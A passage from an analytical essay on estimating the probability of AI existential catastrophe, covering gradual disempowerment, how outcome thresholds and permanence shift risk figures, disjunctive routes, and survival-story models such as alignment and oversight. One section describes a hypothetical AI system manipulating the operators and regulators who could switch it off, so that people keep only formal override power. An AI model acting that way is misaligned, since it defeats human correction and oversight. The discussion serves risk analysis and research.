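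Carlsmith said that his main purpose was to make disagreement productive, and people who disagree about gradual disempowerment could benefit from that just as much. He wrote for a grantmaker, which has to compare the sizes of different problems before it spends money, but it is conjecture that he needed numbers for that reason.

An author's purpose also explains only why that author left out probabilities, not why so few readers have added them. Other people began to revise, criticise and recombine Carlsmith's premises soon after he published them, and they could start from a list of events with a probability for each. A reader of Critch or Kulveit has to turn a tendency into a list of events before choosing any numbers, and has to decide which events would count as the catastrophe.

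## Defining the outcome when no single event decides it

A step-by-step estimate needs an outcome that either happens or does not. Before a forecaster can estimate the chance that tomorrow will be wet, somebody has to decide how much rain counts as wet. If the outcome is defined as at least ten millimetres of rain in Paris tomorrow, the forecaster can give it a probability, such as 30%.

Misaligned takeover comes fairly close to being a clearly defined outcome. An attempt to seize power usually succeeds or fails, and people would soon know which unless the coup was very quiet. But if people lost influence slowly, they might have slightly less control over the world every year for a century, without any one year standing out as the year of the catastrophe.

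### Ord's decisive event

One common understanding of existential catastrophe seems to exclude a gradual process, even one that does terrible harm. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is a single decisive event, rather than several events that are bad in sum. Ord writes that it must, by its very nature, be "the decisive moment of human history".

Kasirzadeh takes Ord to mean something sudden and cataclysmic. Other passages in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) suggest a broader reading, and Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects several of them. Ord's main concern about climate change is that people alive now might all but lock in a disaster that arrives much later. He dates the existential catastrophe to when that disaster is locked in. Similarly, his risk estimates for the next hundred years include slow catastrophes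 whose point of no return comes within that period.

He also allows for catastrophes in which nothing visibly goes wrong. If humanity could achieve far more than it has, an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress would count as one. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time but may lose a great deal later.

A decisive event in this sense can be slow and hard to see, but there must still be a point after which recovery is no longer realistic. A forecaster can give a probability that such a point will come before 2100, but nobody may be able to identify it, even afterwards. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* describes "desired dystopias", in which a large share of the population favours what has happened, perhaps because they hold the same deeply flawed ideology. It might be that nobody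 in such a world would recognise it as a catastrophe.

### A collapse with a trigger and a decline without one

The two main accounts of slow catastrophe differ in how much of Ord's decisive event they keep. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends with a trigger (the cyberattack on the power grids in her 2040 story) and an unrecoverable collapse. A forecaster can ask whether civilisation will have collapsed by 2070, however long the build-up, and people would notice if it had. This makes her hypothesis closer to takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

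It can still be unclear whether AI caused the collapse. Kasirzadeh allows the trigger to be modest and mentions stress from external events. A society that AI had weakened for twenty years might collapse after an earthquake. To decide whether this was an AI catastrophe, someone would have to judge whether the same society without AI would have survived the earthquake.

Her suggestions about thresholds also suit regulators better than forecasters. She proposes setting critical levels of AI harm by consulting risk assessments, historical precedents and a range of experts, then updating the levels as society changes. That is sensible for an authority that wants early warnings, but nobody could fairly judge a forecast made in 2026 against a threshold that experts changed in 2035.

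Kulveit and colleagues describe an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence that requires no trigger. It could happen even while each AI system does what its users ask, and without any event that a newspaper would report as the end of human control.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, even better than today, but their share of influence over what happens shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. The table gives examples of both for the three systems the paper covers.

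| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on investments, redistribution or a basic income while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions | AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, or markets stop supplying some necessities |
| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AI systems create most cultural products and choose what people see | Culture changes too fast for people to understand, or harmful ideas spread without needing human supporters |
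| State | Elections continue and public services may improve, but politicians depend on AI to advise them and to write and apply the law | The state treats people as threats or inconveniences, under laws they cannot understand |

Their example of relative loss in culture is the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate traditional art and share knowledge more widely, but their cultures are marginal within the states where they live. In the absolute version of the economic story, people might have cheap, unlimited entertainment in virtual worlds but be unable to afford food or housing.

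A single chain of premises cannot end with humanity as a whole both prosperous and unable to meet its basic needs. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that people will have lost most of their influence by 2100, and that if they have, there is a 20% chance that they also cannot meet their basic needs. A chain ending in absolute disempowerment gives 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%, but leaves out the 24% chance that people lose most of their influence and stay comfortable. A chain that stops at the loss of influence gives 30%, which includes both the comfortable and the destitute outcomes.

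The choice matters because the two conditions are not equally bad, and Kulveit and colleagues judge relative loss differently in the economy and in culture. They think relative disempowerment in the economy would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell. In culture, they write that it is "not obviously bad in and of itself", although it would leave people less able to resist harmful ideas. In their main argument, they use the term "existential catastrophe" for disempowerment so severe that people may be unable to sustain themselves.

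One could adapt Carlsmith's last premise into the claim that relative disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. That claim would be far more controversial than the original, because some people might happily accept a rich and safe life in a world they no longer ran.

The three systems may also change at different speeds. If each could be at one of three levels (no serious loss, relative disempowerment or absolute disempowerment), there would be 27 combinations. An estimator would have to decide, for example, whether a prosperous population under a hostile state counts as the outcome.

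### How the cut-off changes the risk

Even if everyone agreed to consider only the economy, they would still have to decide how much loss is enough. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates. Two forecasters are thinking about the share of the world's spending that people, as opposed to AI systems, will direct in 2100. They agree on these probabilities:

- above one half: 40%
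- between 20% and one half: 30%
- between 5% and 20%: 20%
- below 5%: 10%

They then work out the "risk of human disempowerment", which depends on where they put the cut-off.

| People count as disempowered if they direct | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one half of spending | 30% + 20% + 10% | 60% |
| Less than 20% of spending | 20% + 10% | 30% |
| Less than 5% of spending | 10% | 10% |

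Two forecasters who agree completely about what will happen will announce risks of 60% and 10% if the first uses the highest cut-off and the second uses the lowest. An audience would reasonably conclude that they expect very different futures.

Forecasters who disagree can also report the same risk. A third forecaster might give people a 70% chance of directing more than half of all spending in 2100. She would report a risk of 30% if her cut-off were one half. Someone who shared the first two forecasters' gloomier view would report the same risk with a cut-off of 20%.

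A simple identity shows how much the cut-off can matter. If S is the share and a is a lower cut-off than b, then

P(S below b) − P(S below a) = P(S between a and b)

Moving the cut-off changes the risk by the probability that the share falls between the old and new values. In the example, the share has a 50% chance of falling between 5% and one half, so moving the cut-off from one to the other changes the risk by 50 percentage points.

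In a typical takeover story, intermediate outcomes are unlikely. If there were a 90% chance that people would direct more than half of spending and a 10% chance that they would direct less than 5%, every cut-off in the table would give a risk of 10%. The definition of takeover is also vague, but the vagueness concerns these intermediate outcomes. Gradual disempowerment passes through them and may stop there, so it is less suited to premise decomposition.

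The share of spending that people direct is also hard to measure. If a woman lets an AI assistant do all her shopping and glances at the bill once a month, it is debatable whether she directs that spending. The share also doesn't show how that control is divided among people. A thousand billionaires could direct 60% of the world's spending while everyone else directed almost none, and even by the highest cut-off humanity would not count as disempowered.

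### Why irreversibility is a second difficulty

A temporary loss of influence would not normally count as an existential catastrophe, so the loss also has to last. Whether it lasts depends on what happens after the date of the estimate.

Suppose the two forecasters agree to use one half as the cut-off and to count only losses after which people never regain half of spending. They now need to estimate the probability of recovery. Again, the numbers are only illustrative.

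| Share in 2100 | Probability | Chance of recovery, forecaster A | Chance of recovery, forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to one half | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| 5% to 20% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Below 5% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

A's probability of a permanent loss is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 22%. The same calculation gives 41% for B. They agree about 2100 and about the cut-off, but B's estimate is nearly twice A's, and perfect statistics from 2100 could not show who was right.

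These figures may also leave out some losses. People could pass the point of no return while still directing most spending, for example if the state could already prevent any future resistance. Ord's way of dating catastrophes would count that future as a catastrophe before 2100, but the forecasters put it in the safe 40%.

Takeover estimates also involve permanence, since Carlsmith's fifth premise requires it. However, an AI system that had seized power would have both a reason and the means to stop people from taking it back, so permanence is a fairly small extra step. For gradual disempowerment, permanence needs a separate argument. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful systems used to collapse eventually if they failed to support basic human needs, and that AI could remove this limit. This is a good reason to think a bad system could last longer than in the past, but it does not show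 that people would fail to act while they still had influence.

A strict requirement of permanence would also exclude other cases that people want to count as existential catastrophes. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a totalitarian regime that uses AI to take over the world. Shortly after the takeover, nobody could be certain that the regime would last. She also imagines a regime with about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and argues that the takeover should still count as an existential catastrophe.

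Her preferred solution is to define the catastrophe by its effect on expected value, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. A simple version says that an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

Here V is the value of the future, and X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The bracket on the right is the value lost through extinction, and α is the fraction of that loss that counts as existential. Greaves accepts that α is somewhat arbitrary and says either 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

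She modifies this version because it can count bad news as a catastrophe. Suppose a regime secretly makes its rule permanent, and the public finds out years later. The discovery would make the future look far worse, so it would count as a catastrophe under the formula, even though the damage was done years earlier. Greaves therefore prefers to ask how much the event itself would cause expected value to fall. The same problem arises with gradual disempowerment. A report in 2080 showing that people directed only 4% of spending might shock everyone, but it would not be the event that disempowered them.

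The definition removes the need to know the future, but it still requires an event. Suppose things go slightly worse than they might have every year for fifty years, and each year the expected value of the future falls by 3% of what is left. The total loss is then about 78% (1 − 0.97^50), but no single year's loss comes close to Greaves's 50%.

Greaves also discusses a definition that compares expected value at two dates, using objective chances instead of probabilities based on anyone's evidence. This definition would count the fifty years together as an existential catastrophe. She finds it less attractive because it requires choosing a level of description, such as psychology or social science, for the chances. That complication may be worth accepting for a slow process.

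### Whether the slow scenario is existential at all

Some critics would reject the question because they think the slow part of Christiano's story could not end in an existential catastrophe. They argue that extinction and unrecoverable collapse are extreme outcomes, and that many AI systems with different owners and goals would fail at different times and in different ways. Some communities in the Amazon and on remote islands hardly depend on modern technology and would survive its breakdown. Europe recovered from the fall of the Roman Empire, although it took roughly a thousand years. A permanent dystopia would need AI systems that worked well together, which is hard to reconcile with systems that keep failing.

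The critics also expect people to have time to react. Companies and governments would introduce powerful AI systems over many years, so they could replace the ones that did harm. If an automated company used too much oxygen, it would face lawsuits and public anger, and an AI system working as a journalist would have reason to report it.

One reply is that this objection assumes the systems break down, while in Christiano's story they may work extremely well for the wrong ends. Humans have driven many species to extinction without planning to, by using the land those species needed. A remote tribe could survive a worldwide power cut, but not the loss of oxygen in Critch's production web scenario.

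Another reply is that lawsuits and newspapers protect people only while people still influence courts and the media. Later, AI systems might settle such matters by bargaining among themselves, and human complaints would count only if one of those systems cared about them. Competition between AI systems could still protect people, but only if at least one powerful system were on their side.

Defenders of the slow scenario can also answer that a catastrophe need not involve extinction or collapse. Convergence Analysis takes this view and counts Christiano's scenario as a catastrophe. This answer could make the term too broad, since almost any future falls short of the best possible one. To prevent this, Ord requires that humanity lose most of its potential, with very little left. Convergence Analysis would add "the vast majority" to the definition and put smaller lasting losses in a separate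 category.

The objection is therefore stronger against extinction through random failures than against a lasting loss of control. Whether that loss is existential depends on how large it is, so the dispute again depends on the choice of cut-off. The cut-off would matter less if Carl Shulman is right to doubt that a partial failure could last, because most of the long-run probability would then lie at the two extremes. A slow process could then have almost as clear an outcome as a takeover.

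### Choosing a threshold anyway

One practical reply is that an estimator can choose a threshold. For example, the outcome could be that people direct less than 20% of the world's spending in every year from 2091 to 2100, according to a named statistical agency. This will either happen or not, so the chain rule applies to it. Carlsmith similarly defined the damage in his fourth premise as more than a trillion dollars.

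The cost is that the estimate now answers a different question. Crossing the threshold might not be a catastrophe, and a catastrophe might happen without it. The two probabilities are related as follows:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given crossing) × P(crossing) + P(catastrophe given no crossing) × P(no crossing)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that people cross the threshold, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if they do and 5% if they do not. The total chance of catastrophe is 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 18.5%. All the disagreements about permanence and value affect the 50% and the 5%. If the estimator publishes only the 30%, readers may mistake it for the risk of catastrophe.

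Greaves describes a similar trade-off when a writer replaces a definition based on value with a more factual one. The factual definition draws attention to the cases that seem most important, but it relies on the writer's own beliefs about which cases those are. Someone with other beliefs may think it focuses on the wrong cases.

The spending threshold shows how this could happen. If people direct all spending today, and the economy grows twentyfold by 2100 while the amount they direct only doubles, their share would fall to 10%, well below the threshold. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment and regard it as a great loss of potential, but an economist who cared mainly about living standards might call it a success.

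An estimator can avoid depending on one threshold by publishing probabilities for several. The two forecasters could report 60%, 30% and 10% together, and readers could use whichever threshold they thought mattered. This takes more work, because each threshold needs its own chain of steps. Widespread automation might be enough to bring the human share below one half, but a fall below 5% might also require governments to stop redistributing income.

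## Adding up several routes to the same outcome

After choosing an outcome, a forecaster still has to consider every important way it could happen. A town might flood because its river overflows, a dam breaks or a storm pushes the sea over the harbour wall. An engineer who studied only the river could estimate that risk correctly and still underestimate the town's total risk of flooding. Carlsmith's chain covers one route to an AI catastrophe, while most structural arguments describe several.

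### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two ways to model a risk. In a conjunctive model, the disaster happens only if every one of several conditions holds, so it can't be more probable than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely condition. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive. Many real risks mix the two. For example, a cellar might flood if heavy rain falls while the drain is blocked, or if a pipe bursts.

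The same event can often be described both conjunctively and disjunctively. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive about catastrophe, which requires all six premises to be true. It is therefore disjunctive about avoiding catastrophe, since any one false premise is enough to prevent it.

The number of conditions for a disaster, or of routes to it, tells us little about how likely it is until someone has estimated the probability of each one. If a disaster needs ten conditions, and each has a 99% chance given the earlier ones, the disaster has about a 90% chance of happening. A disaster with ten separate routes, each with a 0.1% chance, has at most a 1% chance.

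### How overlap changes the total

The probability that at least one of two events happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding P(A) and P(B) counts twice the cases in which both happen, so the last term subtracts them once. With more events the formula becomes long, so it is easier to work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are five routes to a catastrophe and each has a 5% chance. The total chance of catastrophe depends on how often the routes occur together.

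| How the routes are related | Calculation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 5% | 5% |
| They share a cause (explained below) | 0.10 × (1 − 0.5^5) | 9.7% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.95^5 | 22.6% |
| No two can occur together | 5 × 5% | 25% |

In the second row, there is a 10% chance that governments badly mismanage AI. If they do, each route has a 50% chance of happening, independently of the others. If they don't, none of the routes happens. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens is less than half of what it would be if the routes had independent 5% chances.

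Some routes may be less likely to occur together than if they were independent. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post about possible AI disasters, notes that protecting against one scenario can make another worse. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies might prevent misuse, but it could also concentrate power. Suppose governments are equally likely to choose strict control or wide access. Strict control brings a 10% risk of a permanent dictatorship and no risk of catastrophic misuse, and wide access does the reverse. Each catastrophe then has a 5% chance overall, and since they can't both happen, the total risk is the sum of the two, 10%.

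An estimator can avoid judging the overlap directly by taking the routes in order:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

If the first route has a 30% chance, and the second has a 20% chance when the first does not happen, the total is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44%. This is the chain rule again, and it requires the estimator to suppose the first route did not happen and judge how likely the second would then be. If the first did not happen because governments acted wisely, the second should usually become less likely too.

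Adding a route can't lower the total probability, so Carlsmith's chain still gives a lower bound on the whole risk. If someone accepted his 5.1% for takeover and also gave a structural route 5%, with the same deadline and outcome, their total would be between 5.1% and 10.1%.

### Routes through the economy, the state, culture and war

Structural arguments involve many routes because they are about whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues cover the economy, the state and culture, and Kasirzadeh's story adds war. These four areas can fail in 15 combinations, alone or together, and the order of the failures may also matter.

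The formula for separate routes does not cover catastrophes that require a combination of failures. People might survive an economic failure while the state still works, or a failure of the state while they can still support themselves. Suppose each of the four areas has a 10% chance of failing. The next table compares a world where any one failure is catastrophic with one where it takes at least two.

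| How the failures are related | One failure is enough | At least two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| No two occur together | 40% | 0% |
| They are independent | 34% | 5% |
| They always occur together | 10% | 10% |

If failures tend to happen together, the risk in the middle column is lower and the risk in the last column is higher. Bales and Kasirzadeh both emphasise that harms from AI would make one another worse. Whether this makes the total risk higher or lower than it would be with independent failures depends on how many failures a society could survive, which is unspecified in most structural arguments.

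Two arguments may also lead to nearly the same outcome. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an AI system that is certain of its goal and expects no benefit from human correction. To such a system, any chance that people will override it is a disadvantage. If its goal is human welfare, killing everyone would defeat that goal, but the system might still manipulate the few operators and regulators who could switch it off, because harming such a small group would hardly affect the welfare of billions. People would keep the formal power to override the system but could never use it in practice.

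Clark notes that Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar end state arising from competition among companies and institutions, without any AI system planning it. He calls competitive drift and a single system's strategy "independent routes" to that end state, and concludes that it deserves more concern than any particular route.

Either argument could be wrong without refuting the other, but the two routes are statistically dependent. Both need capable AI systems in positions of influence, and careful governments could make both less likely. One route could also prevent the other, since a single system that controlled every important institution would end most of the competition. If each route had a 10% chance, an estimator could not work out whether the total was closer to 10% or 20% just from knowing that Clark derived them separately.

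Clark doesn't estimate either probability. He accepts that an incentive of unknown strength is not a prediction, and says his argument fails if the system's goal gives enough weight to everyone's freedom from manipulation. A second argument for the same outcome is useful to someone who doubts the first, but it adds little if the route it describes is very improbable.

### The dispute over whether ruin is disjunctive

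The AI researcher Kaj Sotala made an early case for considering many routes. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) objects that most discussion assumed a single story, in which a research group builds an AI system that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics could fairly reply that a story with so many details was unlikely. But an objection to one detailed story doesn't refute the others, and Sotala wanted to show how many there were.

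He lists alternatives for each part of a scenario. An AI system might become dangerous by improving itself, by mastering one crucial skill such as cyberwarfare, or through a gradual shift in power. It might escape, or its owners might release it to make money, for ideological reasons or out of desperation. There might be one such system or many. A complete scenario combines something from each list, so the model is disjunctive within each list and conjunctive across them.

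One of his combinations resembles gradual disempowerment. Companies, governments and individuals hand over tasks to many AI systems because this is profitable, until the systems make all the decisions. People know this is risky, but they depend on the systems and like what they get from them. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala says this route can overlap with a sudden one, because a system that has slowly gained a lot of power might then find a way to gain much more.

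Sotala gives no probabilities, and his scenarios don't all end in the same outcome. Some involve a "major strategic advantage", which he defines as enough power to threaten a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe, but he argues that it might weaken institutions and make a later, existential one more likely. Anyone estimating existential risk would have to multiply the probability of such a scenario by the chance that an existential catastrophe follows before adding it to the total.

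Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, made a much stronger claim in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), published under the name So8res. He argued that ruin from misaligned AI is more than 90% likely within our lifetimes, because survival requires many things to go right and failure in almost any of them is enough for ruin.

His requirements fall into three groups. First, the world must be in a state where AI can make things better, which very likely means that one organisation has a lead of several years or that all the leading ones are cautious and friendly. Second, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and notice every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. Third, the organisation that builds AGI must be able to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and must keep the technology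 from spreading. In this model, competition is a reason the requirements might not be met.

Multiplying the chances of meeting such requirements could give a very low chance of survival. If there were ten, each with an independent 80% chance of being met, all ten would be met only 11% of the time. But if one underlying factor decided them all, they would all be met 80% of the time. Soares raises this objection himself and agrees that the requirements are correlated, mostly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances.

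He is still pessimistic because he thinks humanity is not competent enough, and he cites the American government's early response to COVID-19 as evidence. His estimate therefore depends much more on one broad judgement about people than on the length of the list. He gives no probabilities for the separate requirements, so his 90% is closer to a holistic estimate than a calculated one.

Readers also pointed out ways to survive that the list omits and that don't require everything on it to go right. One commenter, titotal, objected to the list's assumption that an early misaligned AGI would defeat humanity. Another pointed out that progress might be slower than Soares expected, or that early accidents might lead to a huge effort to prevent disaster.

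A critic of the disjunctive framing offered a calculation in its place. For the first AGI project, the critic gave these probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps:

- the system has a goal that gives it a reason to take over: 35%
- its developers fail to align it: 25%
- it gets access to real-world resources: 75%
- it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, alone or with other AI systems: 80%

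The product is 5.25%. With much more pessimistic numbers (65%, 85%, 85% and 95%), the critic got just under 45%. On this account, the risk from one project is conjunctive, but any project could cause the catastrophe, so the risk from all projects over time is disjunctive. The critic put the overall risk at about 25%.

At 5.25% each, between five and six independent projects would bring the total to 25%. The critic expected many more projects, but thought that their outcomes would be highly correlated and that later ones would be safer as developers gained experience. The calculation combines repeated attempts along roughly the same route, so it leaves out the case where every project builds an obedient system and competition between their owners does the damage.

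Others demanded an argument for each route. One sceptic observed that a person could list many ways a perpetual motion machine might break down, any one of which would be enough, but that we are confident it will fail because the laws of physics rule out every such machine, including designs nobody has thought of. The sceptic thought that without a similarly general reason, a list of possible failures could not justify a probability of doom above 90%.

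A defender answered with a comparison to self-driving cars. In 2015, someone could have listed many reasons why a badly programmed car might never kill anyone, such as the technology stalling or pedestrians turning out to be easy to avoid. Concluding from that list that a death was unlikely would have been a mistake. The sceptic liked the comparison and said that a probability above 50% needed no special argument. Both examples support the demand for estimates, which a list of ways to survive needs as much as a list of ways to fail.

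### Multiplying the chances that survival fails

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turned the usual calculation around. These three philosophers list ways in which humanity could survive, estimate the chance that each one fails given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply. They use four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
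- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity.

"AI Survival Stories" compares its stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster happens only if something passes through a hole in every slice. Any one of four successes is therefore enough for survival, whereas Soares's model requires many. The two models can be combined, because many of Soares's requirements concern what must happen if nobody stops the development of powerful AI. In a combined model, humanity would survive either through a plateau or by meeting most of his requirements.

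The table gives some of their illustrative estimates. Each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones to its left have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
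| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. In another example, a person gives each of the four stories a probability between 5% and 25%, and the reported risk is between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75^4).

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance can keep the total risk below 5% only by believing that alignment or oversight would succeed more than 75% of the time in the other 20% of cases. Cappelen and colleagues think this is too confident, because conflicts over resources and control make alignment difficult, and oversight would have to work for thousands of years. If the years were independent, even a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year would give about a 63% chance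 of at least one such failure over a thousand years.

This method is especially useful for structural risk because the estimator doesn't have to list the ways AI could destroy humanity. The philosophers deliberately don't specify whether the cause would be weapons, a virus, gradual economic disempowerment or something else. But the estimator still has to define survival. The philosophers count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of meaningful personal choice as destruction, but not a mere loss of political control. Under this definition, humanity would survive if AI systems governed the world but people kept a good deal of freedom in private life, so much of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment would count as survival.

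The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the definition of oversight also fits a world of many AI systems badly. Suppose people have lost control of many powerful, misaligned systems. Humanity might survive because the systems stop one another from taking over. *AI Survival Stories* treats this as an extreme case of oversight, although people are not detecting or disabling anything.

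Dung thinks reclassifying the case doesn't solve the problem, since an estimator who never thought of the case would still give oversight too low a probability, even if the definition of oversight included it. Adding a fifth story called "any other way to survive" doesn't help much either, because nobody can judge the probability of possibilities they haven't imagined.

He concludes that a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, since adding any missing stories would lower the estimate. A list of destruction stories gives a lower bound, as Carlsmith's chain does, so using both would give a range. If someone's lower bound were higher than their upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong. Comparing the bounds is a good test of consistency, but they are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. A forecaster who was too pessimistic about every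 premise in a takeover argument could get a "lower bound" well above the true risk.

In their published replies, Cappelen and colleagues accepted multipolar survival as a fifth story and agreed that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. They compared the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons they might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. Some unlisted reason might keep the friend away, but that would be unusual. The comparison is weak because people know from experience why guests miss parties, while nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI.

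Adding the fifth story, multipolar survival, would lower the moderate optimist's risk estimate modestly. If it had a 20% chance of succeeding when the other four stories failed, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%. The replies also give reasons to doubt that multipolar survival is likely. The AI systems might fight instead of bargaining, misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity, and aligned ones might be weaker than their rivals. Critch's production web, which ends in catastrophe, is also set in a world of many AI systems.

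Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposes two revisions in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She would count a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing as an existential catastrophe. She also argues, using Kasirzadeh's distinction, that a technical plateau would not protect humanity from accumulative risk, because many fairly weak AI systems could make society fragile even if nobody built a very powerful one.

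Vredenburgh models this on financial crises. Banks can hold less and less cash in reserve for years while the system still appears healthy, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. Then a shock causes many to fail together. With AI, too, there may be no early accident to frighten people into stricter rules. That also makes a cultural plateau less likely, since an accident is one of the most plausible reasons for a ban. Vredenburgh recommends testing how well society would withstand shocks, as central banks have done with commercial banks.

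Cappelen and colleagues answered that their model can include accumulative risk because it covers thousands of years. If fairly weak systems caused extinction over several centuries, those systems were powerful enough to do it, so there was no technical plateau. This reading is consistent, but it makes a technical plateau harder to achieve. Estimating the probability of a plateau therefore requires asking whether AI that already exists, or soon will, could slowly cause extinction, as well as whether superintelligence is scientifically possible.

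### Grossi's objections and the problem of unknown stories

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) questions the numbers that a person with no strong opinion would put into the model. If each of the four stories has a 50% chance, the risk is 6.25%, but only if the stories are independent. One way to oversee AI is to use aligned AI, which is impossible if alignment has already failed.

Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and assigns each group a 25% chance of success, half of the original 50%. If alignment fails, only the second group can still work, so oversight fails 75% of the time. The risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.375%, which is one and a half times the original figure. If a third of the methods needed aligned AI and another third needed a successful ban on research, only a third of the original 50% would remain, and the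 risk would be about 10.4%.

The original formula already uses the chance that oversight succeeds after alignment has failed. Someone who chose 50% with this in mind would have no reason to reduce it again. Grossi's calculation is more useful as a warning to people who choose 50% because they know nothing. He admits that it relies on the controversial principle of giving possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to prefer one.

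More broadly, he objects to treating society as a row of separate barriers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments closed borders, households limited their contacts and individuals washed their hands. Each measure could work without the others. Barriers against AI may be much more closely connected. For example, a failed attempt to ban AI research might leave people with outdated safety methods and so increase the later risk.

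Grossi also uses the distinction between risk and uncertainty from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. People facing risk know the odds, as they do with dice, while people facing uncertainty don't, or there may be no odds to know. He argues that an estimate of AI doom involves uncertainty about which survival stories exist and what each choice would lead to, and that the model's percentages hide both.

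Grossi gives the example of a single story for "all other ways to survive". If it has a 50% chance, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. If researchers discover four separate stories inside it and give each a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39% instead. Because the answer can change so much, Grossi thinks neither a single number nor a range is justified without an assumption about the unknown stories.

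The example gives these stories an unusually large effect on the risk. If each of the four had only a 5% chance, the risk would fall from 6.25% to about 5.1%. There is some reason to expect smaller chances, since people tend to notice the most promising ways to survive first. But that depends on how good people are at making lists, which psychologists have tested on a simpler subject.

### A test of what people do with missing branches

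Engineers often draw the possible causes of a failure as a fault tree, with the failure at the top, its causes on branches below, and their causes on branches below those. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees to show how an AI system that improved itself could seize control from humanity. A tree like this helps people look for gaps in one route, but because the failure at the top is an AI system seizing control, it leaves out catastrophes in which no system does.

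Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when branches are missing. They asked participants to estimate how many of 100 failures to start a car had each cause. One group saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees that each lacked three of the named branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have risen by the total that the first group had given those causes.

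| Branches removed | Expected share for "all other problems" | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition system, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

Participants assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake, so knowing the subject did not prevent it.

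If AI forecasters behave the same way, a list made up mainly of takeover scenarios will lead them to give structural risk too small a share. A list of survival stories could make their estimate of the total risk too high, because they would give too little weight to the ways of surviving that it leaves out. The evidence for this is indirect, because the participants divided up 100 failures that had already happened, while an AI forecaster also has to judge whether there will be a failure at all.

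In the same experiments, people gave a cause more weight when the researchers split it into two branches. Someone who lists the economy, the state, culture and war separately but puts takeover on a single line might therefore give structural risk too large a share.

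## Estimating steps that feed back on one another

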